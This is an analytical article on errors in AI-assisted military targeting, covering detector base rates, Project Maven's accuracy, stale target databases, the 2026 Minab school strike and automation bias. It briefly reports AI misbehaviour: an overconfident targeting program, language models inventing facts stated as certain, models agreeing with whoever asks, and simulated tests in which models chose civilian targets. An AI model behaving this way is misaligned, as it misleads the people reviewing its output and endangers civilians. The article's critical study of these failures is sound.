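A program's confidence can far exceed its accuracy, as an Air Force test showed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental program that had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Developers can rescale scores to fit a set of checked detections, but rescaling them for the first sensor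 would probably not have helped with the second.

### When real targets are rare

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The base rate, the share of examined objects that are real targets, is 1%. The detector finds 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 objects, which gives 90 true alerts and 495 false ones. A reviewer then approves 95% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones. Of the roughly 135 approvals, 37% are wrong.

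Neither the detector nor the reviewer is obviously bad, but even a small error rate across 9,900 non-targets produces many mistakes. The detector classifies 95% of all the objects correctly. A detector that flagged nothing would score 99%, so accuracy is a poor measure when targets are rare.

The table shows what happens if one thing changes and everything else stays the same.

| Change | Real targets approved | Other objects approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
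|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 49.5 | 37% |
| The detector finds 99% of real targets | 94.1 | 49.5 | 34% |
| The reviewer passes every true alert | 90 | 49.5 | 35% |
| The detector wrongly flags 2.5% instead of 5% | 85.5 | 24.8 | 22% |
| The reviewer passes 5% of false alerts instead of 10% | 85.5 | 24.8 | 22% |
| The search covers an area where 2% of objects are targets | 171 | 49 | 22% |
| A higher threshold cuts detection to 80% and wrong flags to 1% | 76 | 9.9 | 12% |
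| A second reviewer, equally good and fully independent, must also approve | 81.2 | 5 | 6% |

The second reviewer helps most, but only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If half of the false alerts that fool the first reviewer also fool the second, 23% of approvals are still wrong. Two people looking at the same blurred picture with the same label may well do worse. Raising the threshold needs no extra staff, though the detector then misses 20 real targets instead of 10.

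The reason for the pattern is easier to see in odds:

odds that an approved object is a real target = (100 / 9,900) × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.95 / 0.10) = 1.73

Odds of 1.73 to 1 equal a 63% chance. Halving either of the small numbers, 0.05 or 0.10, doubles the odds. Improving the large numbers raises them only slightly, because those numbers are already close to 1. A higher detection rate advertised by a vendor is therefore less useful than a reduction in either small number, at least for preventing mistaken attacks.

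A hurried reviewer may also pass more than 10% of the false alerts. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If haste raises the share of false alerts that pass to 30%, then 63% of the approvals are wrong. If the reviewer passes every alert, 85% are wrong.

Base rates also change what a score means. Suppose developers calibrate a detector on a test set in which half the objects are targets, so that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the object is a target, or odds of 9 to 1. In an area where only one object in 100 is a target, the starting odds are 99 times lower. The same score then means odds of 1 to 11, or a chance of about 8%, even if the objects look the same as they did in the test.

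### Where the 60% figure for Maven comes from

News reports often say that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. Two separate measurements have produced that number, several years apart.

The older one dates from December 2017, when analysts in the Middle East tried Maven on video from a small ScanEagle drone. A few days into the trial, it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). After little more than a week and six revisions of the algorithm, the figure was about 80%.

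The figures people now quote come from an article Manson wrote for Bloomberg in early 2024, after seeing a demonstration at the XVIII Airborne Corps. According to Nordot's summary of the article, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what they measure. The 60% figure could mean that Maven found 60% of the tanks and missed the rest, or that 60% of its "tank" labels were right, so 40% of the boxes that reached an analyst were wrong. The second would be much more worrying for someone trying to prevent mistaken attacks.

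The figure for human accuracy is also less reliable than it looks. Manson later told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Even for much simpler tasks, measured human accuracy depends on who took the test and how. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, cites three experiments in which people read handwritten digits from the same collection, with error rates of 1.51%, 2.37% and 2.5%. The Maven team also argued that the comparison was unfair, because an algorithm can search far more ground than any person and leave the checking to people. That is a good argument for using a detector to search, but it makes the accuracy of the human checks more important.

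Other published figures for Maven's performance vary by location. In Somalia, where it arrived in late 2017, more than half of its detections were wrong, although it once spotted a man hiding in bushes whom the people watching had all missed. Its accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30% and rose again after retraining, Manson told The Wire China. She also said that the newer algorithms for Chinese ships can recognise a destroyer but are still less accurate than anyone would like.

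None of the Pentagon's public figures for the 2026 Iran campaign appears to measure detection accuracy. Casualty records can't substitute for such a measure, because the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven. The 60% figure is almost three years old, and developers have had time to retrain the models and collect far more data, so it is not a reliable estimate of how Maven performs today. It is more useful for showing that the same system could be at 60% in good conditions and 30% in snow.

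### Snow, new terrain and ordinary objects

A detector learns whatever separates the classes in its training pictures, including the background. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven in 2017, told Government Executive that the trial area had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training videos, as well as animals that the videos lacked, and that the first five days of a deployment were important for refining the algorithm. The Philippines had different objects on a mostly green background. In Ukraine, the models had trouble with snow and couldn't distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so an analyst who relied on them could have proposed attacking a wreck.

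Vehicles of the same type can differ enough to reduce a model's accuracy. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested recognition in radar images of military vehicles. A model trained on one T-72 tank recognised that tank 93% of the time but other T-72s only 72% of the time. For the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, accuracy fell from 80% to 68%. An earlier group reported 95% on the same dataset, but it had trained and tested on the same vehicles, in the same configurations and against the same backgrounds. Models trained entirely on simulated images reached 77% for the T-72 and 80% for the BMP-2, so varied simulated images prepared a model better for an unfamiliar vehicle than real images of a single one.

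Weather affects some models more than others. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) added artificial falling snow to test pictures for a rescue drone. Accuracy fell from 73% to 58% with a simple network, but only from 94% to 90% with a stronger one. Snow lying on a vehicle is a different problem because it hides the outline. At sea, if a boat has only one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt its tracking of a ship.

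Camouflage is harder to test because the enemy is trying to defeat the detector. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". The detector may draw no box around a hidden vehicle, and it can give a very high score to a decoy built to look like a launcher. In an area with many decoys, the highest-scoring detections aren't necessarily the safest to approve.

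Ordinary objects can also look like weapons, especially if the viewer expects an attack. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children, after observers mistook water jugs in his car for explosives. In November 2023, an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters in Lebanon after the family had loaded water into their car. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* suggests that algorithms trained on car bombs may have flagged both cars, but concedes that it is impossible to know. This looks unlikely for Kabul, since Kraus says Maven played no part in that strike. A Maven team member claimed that the software would have saved those ten people, but nobody can test that either. A camera can show a man putting containers into a car but not what is in them, so the label "explosives" needs other evidence,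 whether a person or a program applied it.

A reviewer should ask for test results from the same region, season, sensor and viewing angle. If there are none, the meaning of the confidence score is unknown. A unit can roughly estimate how often the detector's labels are right by taking 100 recent detections at random and having analysts identify the objects from better pictures, without seeing the labels. If 60 labels are right, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. This check doesn't measure how many objects the detector missed.

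### Whether systems recognise protected emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical and relief workers whom the law of war protects. According to Just Security, the US Department of Defense does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers, and has no standard for measuring whether they do. The article also says that the emblems appear to be missing from the training data or treated as background. It cites no test of a system in use, so the public can't tell how well any of these systems would recognise the emblems.

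Relief workers can resemble soldiers in other ways. They drive armoured vehicles in convoys, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and talk regularly to armed groups to arrange safe passage. Many carry their own organisation's logo instead of one of the three protected emblems, so a detector trained to recognise only those emblems would miss them. In April 2024, Israeli forces struck a visibly marked World Central Kitchen convoy.

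Just Security proposes a pass/fail test in which the software must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. Commanders would also have to confirm that a system had been checked against the relief organisations in their area. An obvious objection is that fighters could paint a red cross on an ammunition lorry. But an emblem alert need only send the case to a person, who can look for signs of misuse. (Whether the law requires such tests is a separate matter.)

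Testers would need about 300 varied examples without a single miss to show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than one emblem in 100. They would also have to test at realistic distances. At 10 kilometres, a red cross two metres wide is less than one pixel wide in the 30-degree view of the camera from the earlier worked example, and about 22 pixels wide in the 1-degree view. A heat-sensing camera may not show paint at all. So although detecting an emblem is a good reason to stop, failing to detect one is weak evidence that a vehicle is military.

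### When a language model writes the summary

Language models move the reviewer further from the original imagery. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that xAI's Grok, one of the models connected to Maven, generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets that US forces engaged within 96 hours. They warn that the output of such models can include invented facts worded as if certain, and that a single smooth interface makes it hard to see where information came from or how old it is.

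If an AI system has a narrow task, operators have a fairly good idea of what its results should look like, as Air Force general Luke Cropsey explains in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Few people have that intuition about a summary of 40 intelligence reports. A false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one, and a summary that omits the only report of children nearby may be easier to read than one that includes it.

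Little public evidence shows how often this happens in targeting. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey) argues that companies test their models in calm, static conditions that reveal little about how staff use them under time pressure. It also questions a Defense Department claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise, because time saved isn't evidence of accuracy. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) found that all three models tested chose some civilian targets in 90 simulated crises. The average ranged from 0.9 strikes per simulation for Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 for Llama 3.1. Those models are now old, and the study tested their choices rather than their summaries, but the differences between them are a reason to repeat any test when the Pentagon replaces the model behind Maven.

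Suppose a model drafts a justification for striking the launcher beside the farm road. Each statement needs its own check.

| Statement in the draft | What the reviewer opens | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "A launcher is beside the road" | The original picture, without the label | The source said "possible launcher", and the draft dropped "possible" |
| "It has been there since Monday" | Monday's picture and today's | They show two different vehicles |
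| "Three sources confirm it" | All three original reports | Two of them repeat the first |
| "Its crew has orders to fire tonight" | The intercepted message and its translation | The message doesn't exist, or is about another unit |
| "No civilians are nearby" | The record of who looked, when and with which sensor | Nobody looked, so no report mentions any |

The work goes in this order:

1. Split the draft into single statements.
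2. Open the original record behind each one. A reference supplied by the model is only a pointer, and may lead to a real document that doesn't support the statement.
3. Check that the record is about the same object, place and time, and is as certain as the draft.
4. Mark each statement as observed, inferred or unsupported, and delete the unsupported ones.
5. Search the original files for the site itself, without using the draft, for anything that argues against the attack.

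The last step is the easiest to skip because the draft can look complete without it. Tracing sentences to their sources can expose an invented message but not a missing one. In the Minab case, the American military missed a note saying that one of its targets was a school, according to The Decoder. A summary could have left out that note even if every sentence in it was accurate.

Asking the model to check its own draft is a weak substitute for human verification. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson notes that models tend to agree with the person asking, so "Is this a valid target?" is a worse prompt than "List every report that suggests this isn't a valid target." Even with the better prompt, the model can only search the files it has access to, and someone still has to open the reports it finds.

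Small error rates add up over a long draft. If a draft contains 12 statements and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, about one draft in five contains at least one error. At 340 targets a day, about 73 drafts would contain an error. Tracing every statement at a minute each would take 68 hours of staff time a day, not counting the search for missing evidence. Staff can reduce this work by asking for short drafts that contain only the statements on which the decision depends, with the original record attached to each.

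## Checking that a site is still what the database says

Unlike a detector's label, which describes a picture taken at a known time, a building's label in a target database records what somebody concluded about it, perhaps many years ago. The occupants may have changed since, so the reviewer has to find out what people use the building for now and when someone last checked.

### Which checks American rules require

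The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out eight steps for proposing a site as a target, adding it to an approved list and keeping its entry up to date. The rules in force in 2026 may differ in detail. Vetting tests the intelligence behind a target. It comes before validation, in which an authorised officer hears a legal adviser's recommendation and decides whether an attack would be lawful and useful. Officers validate a site once for planning and again for the attack itself.

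Validation is mandatory, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff let commanders skip vetting, although they advise against it and warn that it may significantly increase the risk. The Pentagon's April 2026 revision of its joint targeting doctrine still calls vetting an "optional process", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). A site can therefore pass the mandatory legal check without anyone having tested the description the lawyer read.

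American doctrine requires current data, as Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out, and tells targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting an existing label. Commanders therefore have to verify a target, but they don't have to use vetting, the procedure designed for that purpose. An officer who skips vetting should be able to explain how they verified the target instead.

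Each command must also set a limit on how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be. Once the intelligence passes that limit, staff must tell the officer who validates targets, and the target may be taken off the list. A command can weaken this rule by setting a long limit. Staff are also told to vet a listed target again only if they have observed a significant change in what the site does, so a change at a site nobody is monitoring won't lead to new vetting.

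If staff decide that a proposed site isn't a valid military target, they remove it from the target lists for that plan. Under the 2016 instruction, the site goes on the no-strike list only in certain cases, and there is no other prescribed list for it. Analysts can therefore work out that a building is harmless and leave no lasting warning for the next team.

| Check | Question it answers | Status |
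|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Is the intelligence about the site accurate? | Optional, but skipping it is against the Joint Chiefs' advice |
| Validation, with legal advice | If the description is right, would an attack be lawful and useful? | Mandatory |
| Age limit on intelligence | Is the description recent enough? | Mandatory, but each command sets its own limit |
| No-strike list | Has anyone registered this place as protected? | Binding for listed places (an unlisted place may be protected too) |
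| Recent imagery | Does the site still look as described? | Expected when the database entry is old |
| Public maps, websites and business listings | What do people outside the armed forces call the place? | Not a separate step in the 2016 instruction |
| Civilian-harm review | Who is likely to be there, and is there a less dangerous way to attack? | Not mandatory, but routine in the years before 2026 |

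When information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is out of date, officers are supposed to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's imagery before a strike. This comes from New York Times reporting cited in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026).

### MIDB and MARS

Most of these checks use the same database. The Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in changes. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it "unable to meet current needs". The Los Angeles Times reported that six years later, the revised doctrine still made it the authoritative source on foreign military sites and the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists.

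The target list and the no-strike list are in the same database, so comparing them is a weak test. If an old entry describes a school as a naval building, the school will be on the target list and missing from the no-strike list for the same reason. A reviewer who finds no conflict between the lists has therefore learned little about the building.

Under the 2016 instruction, only accounts belonging to the organisation responsible for a record can alter it in the controlled part of the database. Anyone else, including an analyst who notices a possible error, has to send that organisation a change request and wait for a review. This protects the data from careless edits but makes correcting an entry take more effort. At least two of the systems in which analysts write remarks about imagery have had no connection to MIDB, so a remark made there does not update the record.

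Large updates have taken a long time. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, the intelligence agencies began to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea and needed more than a year to update the critical information.

The DIA is replacing MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work. The change is years behind schedule, and both systems are in use. Both supplied outdated intelligence for the first strikes on Iran, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. When staff move a record from one database to the other, the copy may get a recent entry date even though nobody has looked at the site again, so a reviewer needs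 the date of the last observation.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school was full of children that Saturday morning because the Iranian school week starts on Saturday. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. By either count, this was the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children, and UN investigators have found reasonable grounds to call it a war crime.

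The Pentagon has published no findings. On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress had drafted provisions to force its release, but as of early December the report was not known to have been released.

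The history of the site is therefore much better established than the history of the decision. Anyone can check what happened at the site in commercial satellite images, but nearly everything known about the decision comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, including some directly involved in the investigation.

Early accounts disagreed about what kind of error it was. One person told The Washington Post (2026) that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the missiles had hit the school by mistake or whether officials had thought the school was the depot. Either would point to a problem with the coordinate or the choice of building. Officials who later described the investigation said the school site was itself on the list, still classified as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which would mean the missiles hit the building they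 were aimed at.

### Where a check could have caught the error

The first opportunity to correct the database came when the site changed. In 2013, the school and the naval base were part of one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The remaining walls and entrances appear to have been finished by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows marked out for assembly and playground markings. Just Security adds that the watchtowers were gone and that there were three public entrances. The database needed two corrections, but nobody removed the building from the record of the base or added the school to the no-strike list.

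In 2019, according to people familiar with the investigation, an American analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them. The tool the analyst used was one of those not connected to MIDB. The New York Times reported that the analyst also told one other person. A change request would have brought the observation to someone with the power to correct the record and left an open item for others to find.

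Staff then reviewed the building several more times over the following years without updating the entry. It isn't known what questions they had to answer. The 2016 instruction suggests how a review can miss a change of use. When a command asks another unit for detailed work on a target, the request must state that each facility "is still present/has been verified". A former naval building that now contains a school is still present, so a reviewer asked only whether the building exists can correctly say yes without noticing the school.

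The age of the imagery, often given as the cause of the disaster, may not explain it. According to the New York Times, targeting staff were using pictures that nobody had updated for seven years. If that figure is right and the pictures were reasonably sharp, an analyst could have seen the school in them, because the walls were already painted and the playground marked by early 2019, seven years before the strike. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including the data on the naval base, was more than ten years old, as Aydogan (2026) recounts in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. The two figures may well refer to different things, such as the latest picture and the written description. A reviewer needs the date of each, because a new picture doesn't help much if the person looking at it already believes the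 old description.

Public sources would also have helped. The Associated Press found that the school was labelled on online maps and had a website with information about its pupils and teachers, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. It was also in Iranian business listings. Someone could have found this in a few minutes. A listing is reason enough to get a new picture of the site, even though an enemy could invent a school online to protect a headquarters. In this case, the picture would have confirmed the listing.

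*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, the software for developing targets flagged records that needed to be verified again, and senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to produce targets for the start of the war. One source said, "It was obviously old info." This is the most serious of the reported failures because the software had already flagged the records that needed checking.

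The commanders had some reason to keep flagged targets on the list. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a target removed from the first day's list might have been harder to attack later. If a large part of the list carried the same warning, the warning didn't show which records were dangerously wrong. Analysts had also run out of time to update everything, and had started with mobile and high-threat sites. That order makes sense for the safety of aircrews, and mobile launchers do need new positions, but it left buildings until last, and a building's use can change from a barracks to a school while its position stays the same. Commanders could have postponed attacks on flagged buildings that faced a street or had a new wall around them. Leaving one building out of an attack on a naval base would probably have made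 little difference to the operation.

It is unclear whether anyone formally vetted the target. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that this may not have included vetting, an optional process that would have examined new imagery and any disagreement among analysts about the site. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, said that a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said he could barely fill posts as early as 2017.

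A military lawyer would have seen an entry for a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, which is a lawful target, and would have had no reason to object unless they asked how old the description was.

Specialists in civilian harm might have asked who used the building, but no one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The Pentagon had built up these teams after the Kabul drone strike of 2021, and Human Rights Watch (2026) counts them among the improvements in American targeting in recent years. About 200 people once worked on civilian harm across the armed forces. Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a handful of the posts. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations, so restoring the ten posts might not have been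 enough.

At ten minutes per target, reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, which is about 17 hours each for a team of ten or more than four working weeks for one person. Officials said it was unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about this site. Such a review includes mapping the civilians around a target, and a reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing a school on a current map, but not in MIDB.

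Former officers told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people normally look over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. It would be better to run the comparison on every fixed target and have people look at the ones that changed, because software is good at comparing thousands of pairs of images and a person who has only the old information has little reason to notice anything odd. Nobody has said publicly whether staff requested such a comparison for Minab. Israel has its own intelligence on Iran and could have provided a second opinion, but two Israeli officials said the Americans did not discuss this target with Israel's military beforehand.

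There may have been one more chance to check the site after the first missile hit, but accounts of the attack differ. Officials involved in the investigation describe two missiles, Just Security describes three in rapid succession, and Fox News carried a report of two strikes about 40 minutes apart. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. If the gap was 40 minutes, somebody could have looked at the site in between. It isn't known whether anyone did, or whether the crew had programmed all the missiles in advance.

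### What part AI played

In March, people who talked to reporters blamed human error. The preliminary inquiry called the strike a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". Former military officials and others told Albergotti that people had missed changes in satellite images and failed to record public information about the school. They said the armed forces used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this site had probably been on a list for years. Albergotti himself argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can.

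By September, officials involved in the full investigation attributed a larger role to AI. They told the Los Angeles Times that the site had gone into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and had come out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. They said some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information and inconsistencies in the intelligence. The officials couldn't explain why the staff expected this. They described overreliance as one of several causes, along with the old data, the rushed schedule and staff cuts, and did not say that AI had misidentified the school.

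Palantir denied responsibility. Its spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that others were answerable for the data in Maven and for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a fault in the software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often develop their own understanding of what the software does, which can differ from the contract. (Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.)

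Most of this is consistent. People applied the wrong label, or left it in place, long before Maven had the record. The later officials were explaining why nobody removed it in February 2026. Software that works as its maker intended can still make an error more likely to go uncorrected if its users believe it performs a check that it doesn't. Völkerrechtsblog similarly argues that "human error" describes the last decision, but that the system had already shaped what the people making it saw.

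The claim that AI would have avoided the mistake is harder to accept, because Maven contained AI and recommended the site. A program might have found the school by comparing new imagery with old or searching the web for each address, but only if someone had given it that task and the necessary data.

It is still not publicly known whether Maven showed its users the warnings in the target databases. If it did, staff had little reason to think the software had found nothing wrong. Otherwise, moving the record into Maven removed the only visible sign of its age. It is also unclear how much the software's ranking contributed to the choice of this site, since planners had already put the Revolutionary Guards' navy high on their list.

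### Why a faster system spreads a stale record

Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes, according to people involved in the investigation. It sped up selecting sites and matching them to the aims of the operation, but finding out what a building is used for still took as long as before.

A simple model shows what follows. If a share r of sites changes use each year and nobody updates the records, the share of wrong records after t years is

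1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

Suppose that one site in 200 changes use each year, so r is 0.005. After ten years, 4.9% of the records are wrong. Suppose also that the staff can properly check 100 records a day and catch 80% of the wrong ones.

| | 100 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Records that staff check | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong records on the list | 5 | 49 |
| Wrong records that staff catch | 4 | 4 |
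| Wrong records that go forward | 1 | 45 |

With these invented figures, ten times as many targets produce about 45 times as many uncaught errors, because the number of checks stays the same. Many changes of use wouldn't turn a military site into a protected one, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Faster review also removes some accidental checks. Someone who spends an hour on a list of sites may look one up, or ask a colleague why the list includes a building with a football pitch, but is unlikely to do either in a few minutes.

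An old record also looks more trustworthy as it is copied into other systems. MIDB continuously copies its data to other locations, so users see the same outdated entry in many places. Maven shows it beside live video and same-day satellite images, in the same format. Just Security warns that software may have "laundered" the outdated label in this way, giving it an appearance of analytical confidence. Prominently displaying the age of the last observation beside each site would at least let users see which records are old.

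The same speed could help with corrections. If someone fixes the entry at its source, every connected system soon has the right version. The 2019 remark never reached the database, but the old label was already there and spread automatically. Some targeting experts therefore want to link the systems and have software compare each site with public maps, so that a person can review any mismatch. The Pentagon announced a project of this kind in June 2026. It would probably have flagged the Minab school, which was on the maps, but it would miss a site that isn't on them, such as a clinic that opened last month in an unmapped town.

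### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Just Security cites the bombing as an earlier case of reliance on an outdated map, but according to CIA director George Tenet's testimony to Congress that July, the map was only part of what went wrong.

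The CIA had wanted to attack the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought and sold arms. It had the street address, but not the position of the building. An officer estimated the position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets, a method too crude for aiming a bomb, and arrived at the embassy. The military then checked the coordinate against its databases for protected places nearby. The embassy had moved in 1996, and the databases still had it at its old address, so the check found nothing. (China has never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.)

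In Belgrade, the intended target was described correctly but placed at the wrong location, while in Minab, if the later officials are correct, the location was right but the description was wrong. In both cases, somebody needed to ask what was in the building, and current local sources could have answered, such as diplomats who knew where the embassy was or parents in Minab who knew where the school was. Measuring the coordinates again would not have helped, because they matched the buildings that the missiles and bombs hit.

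In 1999, too, an intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the arms agency and raised it with colleagues, but the concern didn't reach anyone who stopped the attack. Much the same happened with the 2019 analyst's remark. Both people reported their doubts, but neither report put a hold on the target itself.

In the Belgrade case, reviewers also treated an empty database search as evidence that the site was safe to strike. A reviewer can test a database by looking up a few schools and hospitals in the same town that are known from other sources. If two out of five are missing, the lack of a warning for the proposed target is weak evidence that it is safe to strike.

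### Questions to put to a site record

This checklist reflects American practice and the reported findings on Minab as of December 2026. Each answer needs the date when somebody observed the site or did the check, since the database entry may have been made much later. If nobody can supply that date, the reviewer should treat the answer as unknown.

| Question | Date to write down | Reason to hold the target |
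|---|---|---|
| What do people use this building for, and who concluded that? | When the analyst reached the conclusion | The record has only a name or a category code |
| What is the newest evidence for that use? | When the sensor or source observed it | It is older than the command's limit, or older than a visible change at the site |
| Is the evidence about this building or about the whole compound? | The latest observation of this building | All the evidence comes from the building next door |
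| What differs between the oldest and newest images? | Both images | A new wall, separate gate, missing watchtower, play area or painted façade |
| Have analysts left remarks in other systems? | The search, with the systems searched | An unresolved remark, or a system nobody could search |
| What do public maps, websites and listings call the place? | The search, in the local language as well | Any mention of a school, clinic, place of worship or home |
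| Is it on the no-strike list, and does that list include known protected places nearby? | The latest update for this town | Known schools or hospitals are missing |
| Did an intelligence organisation vet the target? | The vetting, with the imagery it used | The log says "vetted" but doesn't name who did it or what they examined |
| Has the software flagged the record as old? | The warning and any decision to override it | The only reason given for the override is lack of time |
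| Who will be there at the planned hour? | The last look at the same hour and day of the week | Nobody has looked on a working day or a school day |
| Has anyone looked since the final approval? | The last image before launch | The image shows people or vehicles that the record doesn't explain |

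## How well people catch the machine's errors

A checklist prevents a mistaken attack only if the person filling it in is willing to reject the machine's advice, and does so in the right cases. People can err through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject that advice even when there is good reason to think it better than their own judgement.

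Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a cement lorry as a target because the software labelled its track "launcher". In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the software gave no warning, for example by not searching a farmyard for people because the software drew no "person" boxes there.

### Why one reviewer can have both faults

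Automation bias and algorithm aversion sound like opposite ends of one scale, but they occur in different cases. One does its damage when the advice is wrong and the other when it is right. Suppose a reviewer decides whether an object is military, then sees the software's answer and may switch to it. If the two make their mistakes independently, then

change in accuracy = (1 − h) · a · u − h · (1 − a) · w

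where h is the share of cases the reviewer gets right alone, a the share the software gets right, u how often the reviewer switches to advice that is right, and w how often the reviewer switches to advice that is wrong. A high w is a sign of automation bias and a low u of algorithm aversion. The table shows the result for a reviewer who is right 80% of the time alone.

| What the reviewer does when the software disagrees | Accuracy if the software is right 90% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 60% of the time |
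|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 80% | 80% |
| Always switches | 90% | 60% |
| Switches 60% of the time, whoever is right | 86% | 68% |
| Switches to 60% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice | 90% | 84% |

The reviewer in the third row follows most of the wrong advice and also rejects 40% of the right advice. Telling this person to trust the software less would make them follow less of the right advice as well as less of the wrong advice. Only the reviewer in the last row benefits from both good and bad software, which requires some way to tell which answer is right.

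People have died both because crews trusted a machine that was wrong and because they rejected one that was right. In 2003, Patriot crews believed a symbol that wrongly indicated a missile. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

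### West Point cadets and the public

The same study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants judged whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using a guide to wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice pictures with feedback, they judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of these features partly or wholly hidden. A "team member", described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then usually gave an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

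In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9.0% of the time. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

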